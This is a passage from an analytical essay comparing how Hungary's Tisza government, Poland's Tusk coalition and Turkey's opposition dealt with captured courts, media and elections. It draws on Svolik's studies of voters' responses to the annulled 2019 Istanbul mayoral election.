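Human Rights Watch objected that the plan to remove Sulyok and Polt lacked due process, and that the new age limit resembled the one Fidesz had used to force out senior judges. Amnesty International criticized the choice of Sonnevend. Parliament had 60 days to fill the seat, but Tisza chose a judge within days, without consulting other parties or experts, much as Fidesz had done.

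Orbán accused Magyar of "arbitrary rule", and his party, Fidesz, called the amendment "constitutional revenge". According to The European Conservative's *Magyar Moves To Oust Hungary's President*, Gergely Gulyás, then Fidesz's leader in parliament, said that nobody had forced a president out early since 1990. The president's office, the Sándor Palace, argued in *Questions addressed to the Venice Commission* (2026) that the government had given no legal reason for removing him and had claimed only that a strong democratic mandate allowed it.

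The president's office had a point, because Orbán also called his 2010 victory a revolution at the ballot box that entitled him to remake the state. Fidesz in 2010 and Tisza in 2026 each won about 53 percent of the vote, so if the voters' mandate justifies what Tisza did, it also justifies what Fidesz did.

Defenders need to show that the institutions had stopped working as checks, and they have a good case. The constitution allows for impeaching a president, but the Constitutional Court would decide the outcome. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) argues that nobody could rely on that court to be impartial, given how Fidesz had filled it. The proceedings also had no time limit. On this view, a government that relied on impeachment might wait indefinitely for a captured court to approve the removal of another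 Fidesz appointee.

Chronowski also finds Sulyok's appeal to the rule of law unconvincing. In 2025 he signed, without comment, an amendment that allowed the government to suspend the citizenship of some dual nationals and served as a basis for banning Pride events. He turned to the Constitutional Court only when his own job was at risk. She notes that Hungary's constitution already contained clauses ending particular officials' terms. These are awkward precedents because one removed Baka, another removed the data protection commissioner, and European courts condemned both removals. Chronowski argues that the new clause differs because it serves to restore the rule of law, which the earlier ones served to weaken.

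The Helsinki Committee focused on procedure because purpose is hard to prove. It accepts that fixed terms let officials check the government, and that a parliament may sometimes cut them short if the officials have helped dismantle the rule of law. But the committee says the government must explain publicly what each official did wrong, consult widely and choose successors by a fair process. Hungarian law requires at least eight days for comments, and the government allowed only five. The only reason it gave for removing Sulyok was a serious loss of public trust. The committee warned that without detailed reasons, a later majority could more easily cite the removals as a precedent for dismantling checks.

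The committee wanted the government to go further in one respect. It recommended applying the same objective rule to every constitutional judge whom Fidesz had chosen alone, by ending all their terms, and giving today's opposition a real say in choosing their replacements. Tisza instead removed five judges because of their age or their years in parliament, kept the rest, and went on choosing new judges by itself. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, written by three of the committee's lawyers after parliament had passed the amendment, criticized this choice again (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026).

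How Tisza chooses successors is probably better evidence of its intentions than the removals are. A government would remove Fidesz's loyalists whether it wanted to restore independent courts or capture them for itself, but only a government that wanted independent courts would have a reason to share the choice of new judges with its opponents. By that test, Sonnevend's election is a bad sign, and the new role for judges in choosing court leaders is a good one.

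Jaraczewski (2026) calls the removals perilous but necessary in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*. Sadurski thinks Magyar has decided to "fight fire with fire" and leaves open whether this is good for Hungarian democracy. Scheppele warns that Magyar could take over the machinery Orbán built and become the next autocrat. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, she says the crucial question is whether he can change the system so that it can replace even him.

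The Venice Commission sent a delegation to Budapest on 2 July. Magyar said afterwards that the delegation had voiced no criticism of the amendment, according to Telex's *Venice Commission delegation voiced no criticism of constitutional amendment to remove President* (2026). The commission planned to consider the case in October, three months after Sulyok left office.

### EU money and a new constitution

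The government hurried partly to secure the 18 billion euros. Magyar began negotiating with the European Commission over the money before he took office, and Political Capital wrote in April that the government would have to act on corruption and the rule of law by August to get it. In late July, Jaraczewski still described some of the money as close to expiring for good.

This deadline is a reasonable excuse for moving quickly on the courts and corruption. It doesn't explain the 12-year limit on serving in parliament, which the Hungarian Helsinki Committee considered irrelevant to restoring the rule of law. *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objects to the whole package, arguing that it goes beyond the EU's demands and makes it harder for Hungary to resist Brussels in future.

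The government describes the seventeenth amendment as a temporary measure until Hungary has a new constitution. Work on the constitution was due to start in September but was delayed. In October, according to Világgazdaság's *Magyar Péter bejelentette* (2026), Magyar said that his office had drafted a bill setting out the procedure, with a supervisory body above party politics, and that he expected the process to last at least a year. *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that on 2 December he announced that the bill would come later that week and that Hungary would have a new constitution and election law by 2030.

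The election law may matter as much as the constitution. If it stays as it is, another party could win two thirds of the seats with about half the vote and end officials' terms as Tisza did. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) points out that in the 22 British elections since 1945, which also used single-round districts, only Tony Blair's party came close to two thirds, with 63 percent of the seats in 1997. In Hungary, where parties rise and collapse faster, a party or alliance has won two thirds of the seats in each of the last five elections.

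Magyar has promised to put the new constitution to a referendum, which is valid only if at least half the electorate casts a valid vote. With 8.1 million eligible voters, that means just over four million people, according to *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026) in the pro-Fidesz daily Magyar Nemzet. Tisza won about 3.4 million votes in April. If Fidesz and Mi Hazánk told their supporters to stay at home, Magyar would need some 650,000 people who didn't vote for him in April to cast valid votes, so he has a reason to write a constitution that others can accept. But he could also break his promise, since parliament can still adopt a constitution by a two-thirds vote without a referendum.

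## Poland: undoing capture without the power to change the constitution

Tisza could amend Hungary's constitution within weeks of taking office. In Poland, the coalition that replaced Law and Justice (PiS, from its Polish initials) in December 2023 had 248 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. That was enough to govern, but 28 seats short of the three fifths needed to override a presidential veto and 59 short of the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. PiS had captured courts and broadcasters with only 235 seats, but the president was its ally throughout, while the coalition has had to deal with presidents from the opposing side.

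### How PiS captured the courts and public media

The Constitutional Tribunal has 15 judges, whom the Sejm elects for nine-year terms. Shortly before the October 2015 election, the outgoing Sejm, led by the centrist Civic Platform, elected five new judges, three for seats that fell vacant during its own term and two for seats that fell vacant after it ended. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of them. After PiS won the election, the new Sejm elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore them in.

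The tribunal, where judges appointed earlier still had a majority, ruled that three of the outgoing Sejm's choices were lawful. PiS could therefore fill only two seats, but it kept its judges in all five. Poles call the three judges who took occupied seats *dublerzy*, or understudies, as Szczerbiak explains in *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?* (2026).

In 2016 the government also refused to publish some of the tribunal's rulings. A ruling takes effect only when it appears in the official journal, so a government can disable the court by not publishing its rulings. By the end of that year PiS had filled enough vacancies for one of its nominees, Julia Przyłębska, to become the tribunal's president.

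The captured tribunal soon helped PiS take over the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates for the president to appoint as judges. Judges used to choose 15 of the council's 25 members. In June 2017 the tribunal found fault with the rules for choosing these 15. PiS cited that ruling in December, when it passed a law letting the Sejm choose them and ending the sitting members' terms early. PiS had the votes to pass the law without the ruling, but an independent tribunal might well have struck it down, since the constitution gives the council's elected members four-year terms. This is fairly good evidence that capturing one body made it easier to capture the next.

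PiS also lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges in 2018, much as Fidesz had done in Hungary. This time the EU court stepped in within months and ordered Poland to suspend the law, and the judges returned to work. But PiS had also created two new chambers in the Supreme Court, and the captured council chose their judges.

Capture was easier to undo in the public media. *Democratic Recovery After Significant Backsliding* (Carothers and Carrier, 2025) reports that PiS had replaced the directors of several public media companies with loyalists, who skewed coverage in its favour.

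Capturing the Constitutional Tribunal eventually hurt PiS. In 2016, after mass protests, the party's deputies voted down a near-total ban on abortion. In 2020 the tribunal did what parliament had been afraid to do and outlawed abortion in cases of fetal abnormality, the grounds for almost all legal abortions in Poland. Carothers and Carrier count abortion among the issues that brought young voters out against PiS in 2023.

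Turnout in the October 2023 election was a record 74.4 percent. PiS came first with 35 percent of the vote and 194 seats, but three opposition lists together won 248 seats, enough to make Donald Tusk prime minister. The constitution requires proportional elections to the Sejm, so PiS could not pass a law creating a winner's bonus like Hungary's, and its opponents didn't have to merge into one list to beat it.

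### Getting around the president

Tusk's government wanted control of public television immediately. A PiS law had given the power to appoint public television's managers to a new National Media Council. PiS had a majority on the council until 2028, and changing the law required Duda's signature. The government relied on company law instead. Polish Television, Polish Radio and the Polish Press Agency are companies whose only shareholder is the state, so on 19 December 2023 the culture minister, acting as the shareholder, dismissed their boards and appointed new ones. Duda then vetoed a bill that included 3 billion złoty for public media. Four days later the minister put the companies into liquidation, which let them keep operating under liquidators he chose.

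The government replaced the boards of public media although the Constitutional Tribunal had ordered it not to. Carothers and Carrier report that this drew criticism from across the political spectrum, including from the Stefan Batory Foundation, a pro-democracy group that had also opposed PiS. They add that public media no longer broadcast PiS propaganda but seem to favor Tusk's government. If representing the shareholder allows a minister to replace the boards whenever he likes, later ministers can do the same.

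The justice minister, Adam Bodnar, found a similar way around the law on the national prosecutor, who runs the prosecution service from day to day. Dismissing the prosecutor required the president's written consent. In January 2024 Bodnar announced that the incumbent, Dariusz Barski, had never validly held the post, because PiS had brought him out of retirement under a provision that had expired. On this reading, Barski didn't have to be dismissed, so the president's consent wasn't needed. In September three Supreme Court judges ruled that Barski's return had been valid. The government disregarded the ruling because all three had been appointed through the captured judicial council, and it kept its own prosecutor.

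Since 2024 the government has also refused to publish the tribunal's rulings. It argues that the understudies, their successors and two improperly chosen presidents have "contaminated" the whole body, so none of its rulings count. One unpublished ruling, from June 2024, was unrelated to PiS's hold on power and favoured people whose pensions the state had reduced because they retired early.

The Venice Commission suggested a less drastic solution in December 2024. A deputy justice minister, quoted in wPolityce's *Komisja Wenecka przeciwko wygaszeniu kadencji sędziom TK*, said the commission wanted all the rulings published, if necessary with a note that the wrong judges had taken part or that a ruling was not binding. The government continued to withhold the rulings. ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?* reports that the commission also rejected the government's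 plan to end the terms of all the tribunal's judges at once, but accepted that judges elected to seats that were already filled could be removed.

Company law and creative readings of old provisions could not rebuild the courts, so parliament had to legislate. In 2024 it passed bills to let judges choose the council's members again and to reform the tribunal. Duda used his power as president to refer the bills to the tribunal before signing them, so judges whose own positions were at stake got to decide whether the reforms were constitutional. The combination of a hostile president and a captured court was much harder to get past than either would have been alone.

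But the presidency is not captured. In June 2025 Poles elected Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, with 50.9 percent of the vote, after watching Duda block the government for a year and a half. Some voters presumably wanted the blocking to continue. The next month Tusk replaced Bodnar as justice minister with Waldemar Żurek, a judge who had been the old judicial council's spokesman until PiS replaced its members. Żurek is also prosecutor general, because PiS merged the two offices in 2016 and the coalition has not separated them.

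### What to do with judges the captured council chose

From 2018 to May 2026, the captured council proposed every new judge and every promotion. Estimates of how many judges were appointed or promoted this way usually run from 2,500 to 3,000, out of about 10,000 in Poland. Critics call them neo-judges. Nobody has an exact count of their judgments, but if 2,500 judges each decided 200 cases a year for five years, they would have issued 2.5 million rulings, including divorces, evictions and convictions.

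European courts have mostly ruled on disputed appointments to the Supreme Court. The European Court of Human Rights enforces the right to a hearing before a "tribunal established by law". In *Reczkowicz v. Poland* (2021), a barrister complained that a new Disciplinary Chamber had heard her case. The court held that the chamber was not such a tribunal, because politicians had controlled the council that picked its members. Within seven months it reached the same conclusion about the chamber that rules on the validity of elections and about a panel of the Civil Chamber. In *Wałęsa v. Poland* (2023), brought by former president Lech Wałęsa, it called the problem systemic and told Poland to solve it.

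The EU court was at first more cautious. In 2019 it told Polish courts to decide whether the Disciplinary Chamber was independent, considering how the council had chosen its judges along with the other circumstances. In January 2020 judges from the Supreme Court's older chambers drew a distinction that many lawyers still use. They held that any Supreme Court panel with a neo-judge on it was improper, but that a lower court panel was improper only if the circumstances of the appointment cast doubt on the judge's independence in that case. Earlier judgments would stand, except for the Disciplinary Chamber's decisions. Three months later the Constitutional Tribunal declared this resolution unconstitutional.

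Whether a neo-judge should keep the job and whether his past judgments should stand are separate questions, but the answer to one affects the other. If parliament removed all the neo-judges by declaring that their appointments never took effect, it would be odd to call their judgments valid, since they would have had no judicial authority. Parliament could still keep the judgments in force for the sake of legal certainty, so that people's divorces, for example, would still count. But the courts would immediately lose about a quarter of their judges. In 2024 the Venice Commission advised against cancelling all the appointments by statute. It said that they must be assessed individually, though similar cases could be grouped, and that the judges must be able to appeal to a court.

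Re-testing the judges would follow that advice and generally leave judgments in force in the meantime, but it would be slow. The renewed council adopted 143 resolutions in its first 100 days, according to Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026). Even if every resolution had settled one judge's status, getting through 2,500 judges at that rate would take almost five years, longer than the council's own term. Judges awaiting re-testing would keep deciding cases, and the losing parties could challenge each new judgment because of who had made it.

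Keeping everyone in place would disturb past judgments least, but it would reward PiS for capturing the council and leave the Supreme Court in breach of the Strasbourg rulings.

The plans that Bodnar and then Żurek put forward combined these options. Broadly, young judges who had come from judicial training would stay, because they'd had no other way to enter the profession. Judges who had accepted a promotion would go back to their old court and could apply again. Treating the two groups differently seems sensible, since a 29-year-old who took her first job in a district court is in a different position from someone who jumped several levels to the Supreme Court. Most past judgments would stand, but people who had objected to the judge at the time could ask for a new hearing. This would still leave some people bound by the rulings of judges whom the state had found unfit for the post.

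According to Infobae's *Crisis política en Polonia* (2026), Żurek said of the government's rule-of-law bill in late November 2026, "We have the solution", and added that it needed only Nawrocki's signature. The bill treated neo-judges, especially those in the Supreme Court, as improperly appointed. Nawrocki vetoed it on 30 November. OKO.press' *Nawrocki chroni neo-sędziów i domyka kontrolę nad SN* (2026), a critical account, reports that he also gave neo-judges further important posts in the Supreme Court. In July he had named one to head the chamber that disciplines judges, according to Harper's *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists* (2026).

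That same November the Strasbourg court resumed about 1,600 Polish cases that it had suspended in 2023 to give Poland time for reform. Żurek spoke of "Armageddon" and estimated that damages could exceed 12 million euros, according to Antena 3's *Ne confruntăm cu Armaghedonul*. That is about 7,500 euros a case, a small sum for the Polish state. The bigger problem is that neo-judges are still deciding cases, each of which can lead to another claim.

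### The judicial council changes hands

The government regained control of the judicial council mainly by waiting for the terms of its judges to end. They ended on 12 May 2026, and three days later the Sejm elected fifteen new judges to the council, thirteen of them nominated by the governing coalition. The Sejm used the method PiS had introduced in 2017, which had led the European association of judicial councils to expel Poland's council in 2021.

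Still, the coalition let the old members finish their terms, whereas PiS had cut their predecessors' terms short. Some of the new members also had the support of judges' associations beforehand, according to Wprost's *Przełomowa zapowiedź nowego szefa KRS. W tle decyzja z czasów PiS*. The new members chose Dariusz Zawistowski, a Supreme Court judge who had led the council before, as chairman. But a future majority can now elect its own fifteen and point out that both sides have done it.

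The council proposes judges, but only Nawrocki can appoint them. In November 2025 he refused 46 appointments and promotions, saying some of the judges undermined the constitutional order, according to Adevărul's *Președintele Poloniei vrea mai multă putere*. The old council also left him 35 nominations that he has neither accepted nor rejected. The new council wants to reassess some of them and has asked for 25 files, but he has not handed them over, according to OKO.press's *Nawrocki trzyma w zamrażarce 35 awansów od neo-KRS*.

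### Two rival leaderships at the tribunal

The coalition left vacancies on the Constitutional Tribunal unfilled for more than two years, then elected six judges at once in March 2026. The tribunal had nine judges from the PiS years and needed eleven to sit as a full bench. Nawrocki swore in two of the six. His office said this was enough for a full bench and that it was still checking whether the Sejm had elected the other four properly (Anews, *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov’t bypasses president on judge swearing-in*, 2026).

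On 9 April all six judges took an oath in parliament. Bogdan Święczkowski, the tribunal's president and a former prosecutor close to PiS, let only the two whom Nawrocki had sworn in start work. The Sejm elected two more judges later in the year. Nawrocki accepted one but not the other, Maciej Berek, a former minister and close ally of Tusk, so five of the eight had not been sworn in by the president.

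The law mostly supports the government's position. A 2016 statute requires judges to take the oath before the president, but the constitution leaves the choice of judges to the Sejm. In May the Strasbourg court told Poland to stop obstructing the first four judges while it considered their case. The tribunal ruled the same month that the president's role in the oath was more than ceremonial, but the tribunal was itself captured and was deciding who could join it. In October the Venice Commission concluded that Nawrocki had to accept the oaths promptly, and that if he refused, judges could take them without him provided they followed the essential formalities. His spokesman replied that the commission's opinions are not a source of Polish law, as RMF24's *Jest opinia Komisji Weneckiej w sprawie TK. Rzecznik prezydenta odpowiada* reports.

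On 30 October the new judges entered the tribunal building under state protection. One of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced she was suspending Święczkowski and his deputy for a month and taking charge as the longest-serving judge. Riot police kept both men out. Nawrocki broke off a trip to Senegal, entered the building in the early hours and got into a physical confrontation with the judges.

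Four days later Korwin-Piotrowska called a general assembly, which needs two thirds of the judges to attend. That is ten of the 15, but only the eight elected in 2026 came, as Notes from Poland reports in *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). Her supporters excluded the two suspended leaders and the last understudy from the count, which reduced the total to 12 and the quorum to eight. With one fewer exclusion, they would have needed nine judges. Two of the three exclusions rested on Korwin-Piotrowska's own order.

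The assembly lifted Święczkowski's immunity from prosecution on 18 November, and on 26 November a disciplinary panel suspended him for a year. One reason was that he had prevented five colleagues from hearing cases, according to TVN24's *Sąd dyscyplinarny zdecydował w sprawie Bogdana Święczkowskiego* (2026). Two of the five, Krystian Markiewicz and Maciej Taborowski, sat on the three-member panel that judged him. He may well have broken the law, but an ordinary court would not let the victims decide the case. Święczkowski says that the assembly never legally took place and that he is not suspended.

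### Obeying captured bodies or ignoring them

If Tusk's government had obeyed every institution it inherited, PiS's appointees would have stayed in charge of public television and the prosecution service, and the Constitutional Tribunal would have gone on deciding whether anyone could reform it. By ignoring those institutions, the government has repeated much of what PiS did in 2015 and 2016. It doesn't publish the tribunal's rulings, it decides which judges were validly appointed, and it has used police to settle who controls a court.

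The government's defenders call this transitional justice, meaning exceptional steps to repair earlier violations. Their best argument is that outside courts agree about what needs repairing. In December 2025 the EU court held that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of how PiS had filled seats in 2015 and chosen its president in 2016. In 2016 the Venice Commission and the EU had criticized PiS for withholding rulings. The two governments used similar methods, but independent bodies supported only the later one's main aim.

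PiS replies that Civic Platform started the dispute over the tribunal by trying to entrench its judges shortly before its election defeat. It has a point about two of the five seats, but that can't justify taking the other three. PiS also says that a government may not choose which rulings to obey. That argument is harder to dismiss, because the European courts found fault with the tribunal but did not prescribe the quorum of 3 November or the panel of 26 November. Michal Lebduška, a Czech analyst quoted in ČT24's *Nawrockého „sabotáže“ a Tuskovo řešení „silou“. Ústavní krize trvá už dekádu*, considers Tusk's steps at least borderline.

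The choice of Berek is the worst sign about the government's intentions. In 2024 the government proposed barring people from the tribunal for four years after they held a government post, and the Venice Commission did not object. The proposal never became law, and the coalition then elected Berek, who had only recently left Tusk's cabinet. A government that wanted an independent tribunal could have found a less partisan candidate, which would also have given Nawrocki one less excuse.

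The governing coalition probably could not have restored the tribunal while obeying all of its rulings. But even without a two-thirds majority or Nawrocki's signature, it could have published the rulings with a note, as the Venice Commission suggested, chosen judges without recent political careers, and kept Święczkowski's alleged victims off his disciplinary panel.

### What is at stake in 2027

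If the government is right that it has repaired the tribunal, the new leadership should decide some of the roughly 1,100 pending cases, a few of which have waited more than ten years, and sometimes rule against the government. Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026) reports that Korwin-Piotrowska says the tribunal decided no citizens' complaints in 2026 under Święczkowski, and has promised that this will change. If PiS is right that the repair was really a coup, the tribunal should side with the government in every important case, above all in disputes about the next parliamentary election, in 2027.

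Each side also has reason to think the conflict will win it votes. Polish analysts cited in Gândul's *Ce este „Curtea Constituțională” din Polonia* say Tusk is using the conflict to mobilize his supporters, and a direct fight with PiS helped him in 2023. But the conflict has brought the divided right together. UA.News' *Eight Polish Constitutional Tribunal judges plan meeting* reports that the leaders of rival right-wing parties joined PiS politicians in protest near the tribunal, though the political scientist Ben Stanley thinks their unity may not last.

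A right-wing government would have Nawrocki on its side until 2030, so it would not face the veto that has held Tusk back. Judges elected by Tusk's majority would hold eight of the tribunal's fifteen seats until 2035, but the new government could end their majority simply by declaring that the five judges whom the president did not swear in had never taken office. Tusk's ministers have made the same kind of argument about Barski and the understudies.

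If the 2027 election is close, the two sides may not agree on who won. The Supreme Court chamber due to rule on the result consists of judges the captured council chose, and both European courts have held that the chamber is not a properly independent court. It also confirmed the election that brought Tusk to power and the one that made Nawrocki president.

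## Turkey: what voters do when an election is cancelled

Istanbul elected a mayor twice in 2019. On 31 March, Ekrem İmamoğlu of the Republican People's Party (CHP), then Turkey's main opposition party, beat Binali Yıldırım of Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) by 13,729 votes out of almost 8.9 million. NHPR's *Opposition Candidate Wins Again In Rerun Of Istanbul's Mayoral Election* (2019) reports that İmamoğlu had spent only 18 days in office when the Supreme Election Council annulled the result. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) describe the council as dominated by Erdoğan's appointees. Some people urged the opposition to boycott the rerun, but it took part, and on 23 June İmamoğlu beat Yıldırım again, by 806,014 votes.

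The legal case for the annulment was weak. At 754 of the city's 31,186 ballot boxes, the person in charge was not a civil servant, although the law normally requires one. But the AKP's own observers had signed off on the results at nearly all of those boxes. The same officials had counted the votes for district mayors and councils, where the AKP did better, and the election council let those results stand. The election council voted seven to four for the annulment, with its chief judge dissenting.

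The rerun comes close to an experiment on how people react when a government has an election cancelled, because the voters and the main candidates were the same both times.

### Where the extra votes came from

In *Voting Against Autocracy*, Svolik (2023) distinguishes three ways voters could have punished the AKP. They could have switched to the CHP, turned out for the CHP after abstaining in March, or stayed at home after voting for the AKP in March.

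The results alone are not enough to separate vote switching from changes in turnout. Between March and June, the AKP's vote fell by 2.08 percent of the electorate and the CHP's rose by 5.42 percent. Perhaps 2.08 percent switched from the AKP to the CHP and another 3.34 percent newly turned out. Or perhaps nobody switched, 2.08 percent stayed at home and 5.42 percent newly turned out. To estimate each, Svolik used surveys of 6,247 Istanbul residents, who told pollsters shortly before the rerun how they had voted in March and what they planned to do in June. He weighted the answers to match the real results at each ballot box.

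| Movement between March and June | Against the AKP | In its favour | Net change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the AKP and the CHP | 298,000 | 88,000 | 420,000 |
| Between abstention and the CHP | 399,000 | 38,000 | 361,000 |
| Between the AKP and abstention | 220,000 | 210,000 | 10,000 |

More people newly turned out for the CHP than switched to it from the AKP, but each switch moves the margin by two votes, so both groups had about the same effect. Lower turnout among AKP voters hardly changed the margin, because the party gained almost as many new voters as it lost to abstention.

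"Turned out" is slightly misleading, since Svolik counts votes for small parties and invalid ballots as abstentions. Official turnout rose only from 83.9 to 84.5 percent. Many of the CHP's new voters had probably gone to the polls in March too, but voted for a minor candidate or spoiled their ballots.

Something other than the annulment might have caused the swing. Svolik looked most closely at the economy, which was in a currency crisis. He calculates that an economic shock big enough to explain the swing would have had to be as bad as a 4.6 percent rise in unemployment within three months, worse than anything in the AKP's seventeen years in power. It would also have had to affect only Istanbul. The close March result may have drawn some people to the polls by showing them that their votes mattered, but that wouldn't explain why AKP voters switched.

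*Partisanship Versus Democracy* is less hopeful about the rerun, noting that 45 percent of voters still chose the AKP after it had overturned an election. Svolik's own figures partly support this view. About 88 percent of the electorate did the same thing in June as in March. Of the roughly 4.2 million people who voted AKP in March, about 7 percent switched and 5 percent stayed home. Yet 27 percent of the AKP's March voters told pollsters they reacted negatively to the annulment, so more than half of those who disliked it seem to have voted for the party again.

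### Why most voters stay with their party

Surveys that ask people whether they support democracy can't explain this, because almost everyone says yes. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) instead asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between two made-up candidates. They randomly varied each candidate's party, policies and other traits, including whether the candidate endorsed an undemocratic measure. Because of this randomization, comparing candidates who endorsed such a measure with those who didn't shows how much support they lost by endorsing it.

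Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost, on average, 11.7 percent of their vote share. They lost only 3.5 percent in match-ups that resembled real elections, where party and policy usually go together. About 13 percent of respondents were willing to desert their own party's undemocratic candidate when that meant voting for the other party. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient towards their own side, and both punished candidates more severely for adultery and unpaid taxes than for attacks on democracy.

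Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. On the eve of a 2017 congressional election in Montana, one of the candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so they could compare those votes with the ones cast on election day, precinct by precinct. Voters crossed party lines to punish the assault only in politically moderate precincts.

Their explanation is polarization. In their model, voters and candidates have positions on a left-right scale. A voter at x loses α(x − x₁)² if the candidate at x₁ wins, plus δ if that candidate is undemocratic. When both candidates respect democracy, the electorate divides halfway between them. If the right-wing candidate, at x₁, becomes undemocratic, the dividing point moves towards him by δ/(2α(x₁ − x₂)), where x₂ is his opponent's position. He loses the supporters between the old dividing point and the new one.

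Suppose the candidates are at −1 and 1, voters are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and α and δ both equal 1. The dividing line between the two candidates' voters moves by 0.25, and the undemocratic candidate loses one in eight of his supporters. If the candidates move apart to −2 and 2, he loses only one in sixteen. His supporters care about democracy as much as before, but defending it means accepting a government whose policies they like much less. If voters also move towards the extremes, even fewer of them are near the dividing line.

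After the Istanbul rerun, Svolik ran a similar experiment with 712 people across Turkey. When an AKP candidate proposed firing government employees who had not voted for the party, his share of the two-party vote fell from 55 to 32 percent. About half of the voters he lost moved to the opposition and the rest abstained. In the real rerun, the AKP's share of the two-party vote fell by less than 5 points. Voters can abandon an invented candidate more easily than Erdoğan's party, and respondents knew only a few other things about the candidate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that voters object to such measures than of how many would change their vote.

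Before the experiment, respondents rated how democratic various practices were on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they gave 2.2 to a president's refusal to leave office after a narrow defeat. This suggests that many AKP voters knowingly tolerate violations of democratic rules, at least when the violations are this blatant. The rating is weaker evidence about technical changes to court procedure.

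The Istanbul rerun shows that even in a sharply polarized country, a small group of switchers can be enough to change the result if the two sides are nearly level. Politicians can also make switching easier. Wuthrich and Ingleby (2020), in *The Pushback Against Populism*, describe how İmamoğlu treated AKP supporters with respect and campaigned on everyday economic problems. In the model's terms, he reduced the distance voters saw between the parties.

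Voters also tolerate backsliding for reasons other than polarization. Grillo and colleagues point out that voters in Luo and Przeworski's model may tolerate it even though they all want the same policies.

### A challenger under the presidential system

A 2017 referendum replaced Turkey's parliamentary system with a presidential one. The electoral council helped then too, by deciding on voting day to count ballots without an official seal. The new system gave Erdoğan more power but also made him easier to beat. Brookings' *Erdoğan’s tactical gamble in Istanbul proves a strategic mistake* notes that the AKP could once win a majority in parliament with less than 40 percent of the vote, whereas a president needs more than half. Opposition parties that would never merge can unite behind one presidential candidate, so a politician who appeals across party lines is a much greater threat than before.

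İmamoğlu had shown that he was such a politician. In November 2019 he called the people who had cancelled the March election fools, and prosecutors later charged him with insulting officials. A court convicted him in December 2022, a few months before the presidential election. The CHP's leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, ran instead and lost to Erdoğan.

In the local elections of March 2024, the CHP made large gains and İmamoğlu won Istanbul again. By May 2026 the authorities had detained or arrested more than 20 CHP mayors and hundreds of municipal officials, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court suspends CHP leadership, reinstates former chairman Kılıçdaroğlu*.

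On 18 March 2025, Istanbul University annulled İmamoğlu's degree. The constitution requires a president to have a degree. Police detained him the next day. On 23 March a court ordered him held on corruption charges, while CHP members were voting to make him their presidential candidate. Large protests followed, but he stayed in jail.

İmamoğlu's trial began in March 2026 with 436 defendants. Prosecutors accuse him of leading a criminal organization that took bribes and rigged tenders, and are seeking a sentence of 828 to 2,352 years for 142 alleged acts, Daily Sabah's *Former Istanbul mayor’s trial adjourned amid 8 releases* reports. İmamoğlu denies the charges and calls the case political. Some of the evidence comes from secret witnesses. Hürriyet Daily News' *Court to hear witnesses as 3rd hearing opens in Istanbul Municipality case* cites opposition leader Özgür Özel as saying that one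 of these witnesses had withdrawn their statements. İmamoğlu's lawyer, also a defendant in the case, spent about seventeen months in custody before the court released him in November, Vesti.bg's *Турски съд освободи адвоката на Екрем Имамоглу* reports. The court then adjourned until 4 January 2027 so that prosecutors could prepare their closing arguments.

On 18 November 2026 another court sentenced İmamoğlu and eight others to two years and one month for buying votes at a 2023 CHP congress, and banned him from politics, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Istanbuls Ex-Bürgermeister Imamoglu mit weiterem Politikverbot belegt* (2026). The ban takes effect only if the higher courts uphold it. The court acquitted three other defendants, according to Report's *CHP-nin qurultay işi üzrə məhkəmə qərarı açıqlanıb* (2026).

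### How the CHP lost its leaders

At the same congress, Özel had replaced Kılıçdaroğlu as party leader. Lütfü Savaş, a CHP delegate and former mayor, sued to annul the congress. In October 2025 an Ankara court dismissed the case as moot, because the party had since held another congress and re-elected Özel. On 21 May 2026 an appeals court reversed that ruling. It declared the 2023 congress and every later one void, suspended Özel and reinstated Kılıçdaroğlu, as Daily Sabah's *Turkish appeals court removes CHP leadership, reinstates Kılıçdaroğlu* reports. Police later forced their way into the party's headquarters, where Özel's supporters had gathered.

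Özel called the ruling a "judicial coup". The AKP's spokesman replied that the courts were dealing with allegations that had come out of the CHP's own infighting, according to The Media Line's *Court Ruling Throws Turkey’s Main Opposition Into Leadership Crisis*. A CHP member did bring the case, and Kılıçdaroğlu's supporters believe Özel and his allies bought votes. Even if they did buy votes, the delegates had chosen Özel again by the time the appeals court ruled.

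The reinstated leaders dismissed the party's lawyers and dropped its appeal. On 24 July Özel and 90 other members of parliament left the CHP to found the New Party, which is now the main opposition. İmamoğlu has joined it too. Hürriyet Daily News' *CHP drops appeal against ruling on 2023 convention* reports that the CHP plans a congress as early as March 2027.

Turkey's top appeals court might never examine whether the ruling was right. Hürriyet's *CHP butlanda temyizden feragat etti* explains that the court can close the case if every litigant withdraws, and that only Savaş's appeal reportedly remained in September. The New Party disputes that the CHP's withdrawal prevents a review. In October it was preparing to go to the European Court of Human Rights without waiting for the Turkish court, according to Son Dakika's *YENİ Parti, CHP kurultayının iptalini Yargıtay'ı beklemeden AİHM'e taşıyacak*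 (2026).

In June a court also annulled the 2023 congress of the smaller Motherland Party, as Cumhuriyet's *Bir parti hakkında daha 'mutlak butlan' kararı verildi* (2026) reports.

### Lose, cancel the vote or remove the candidate

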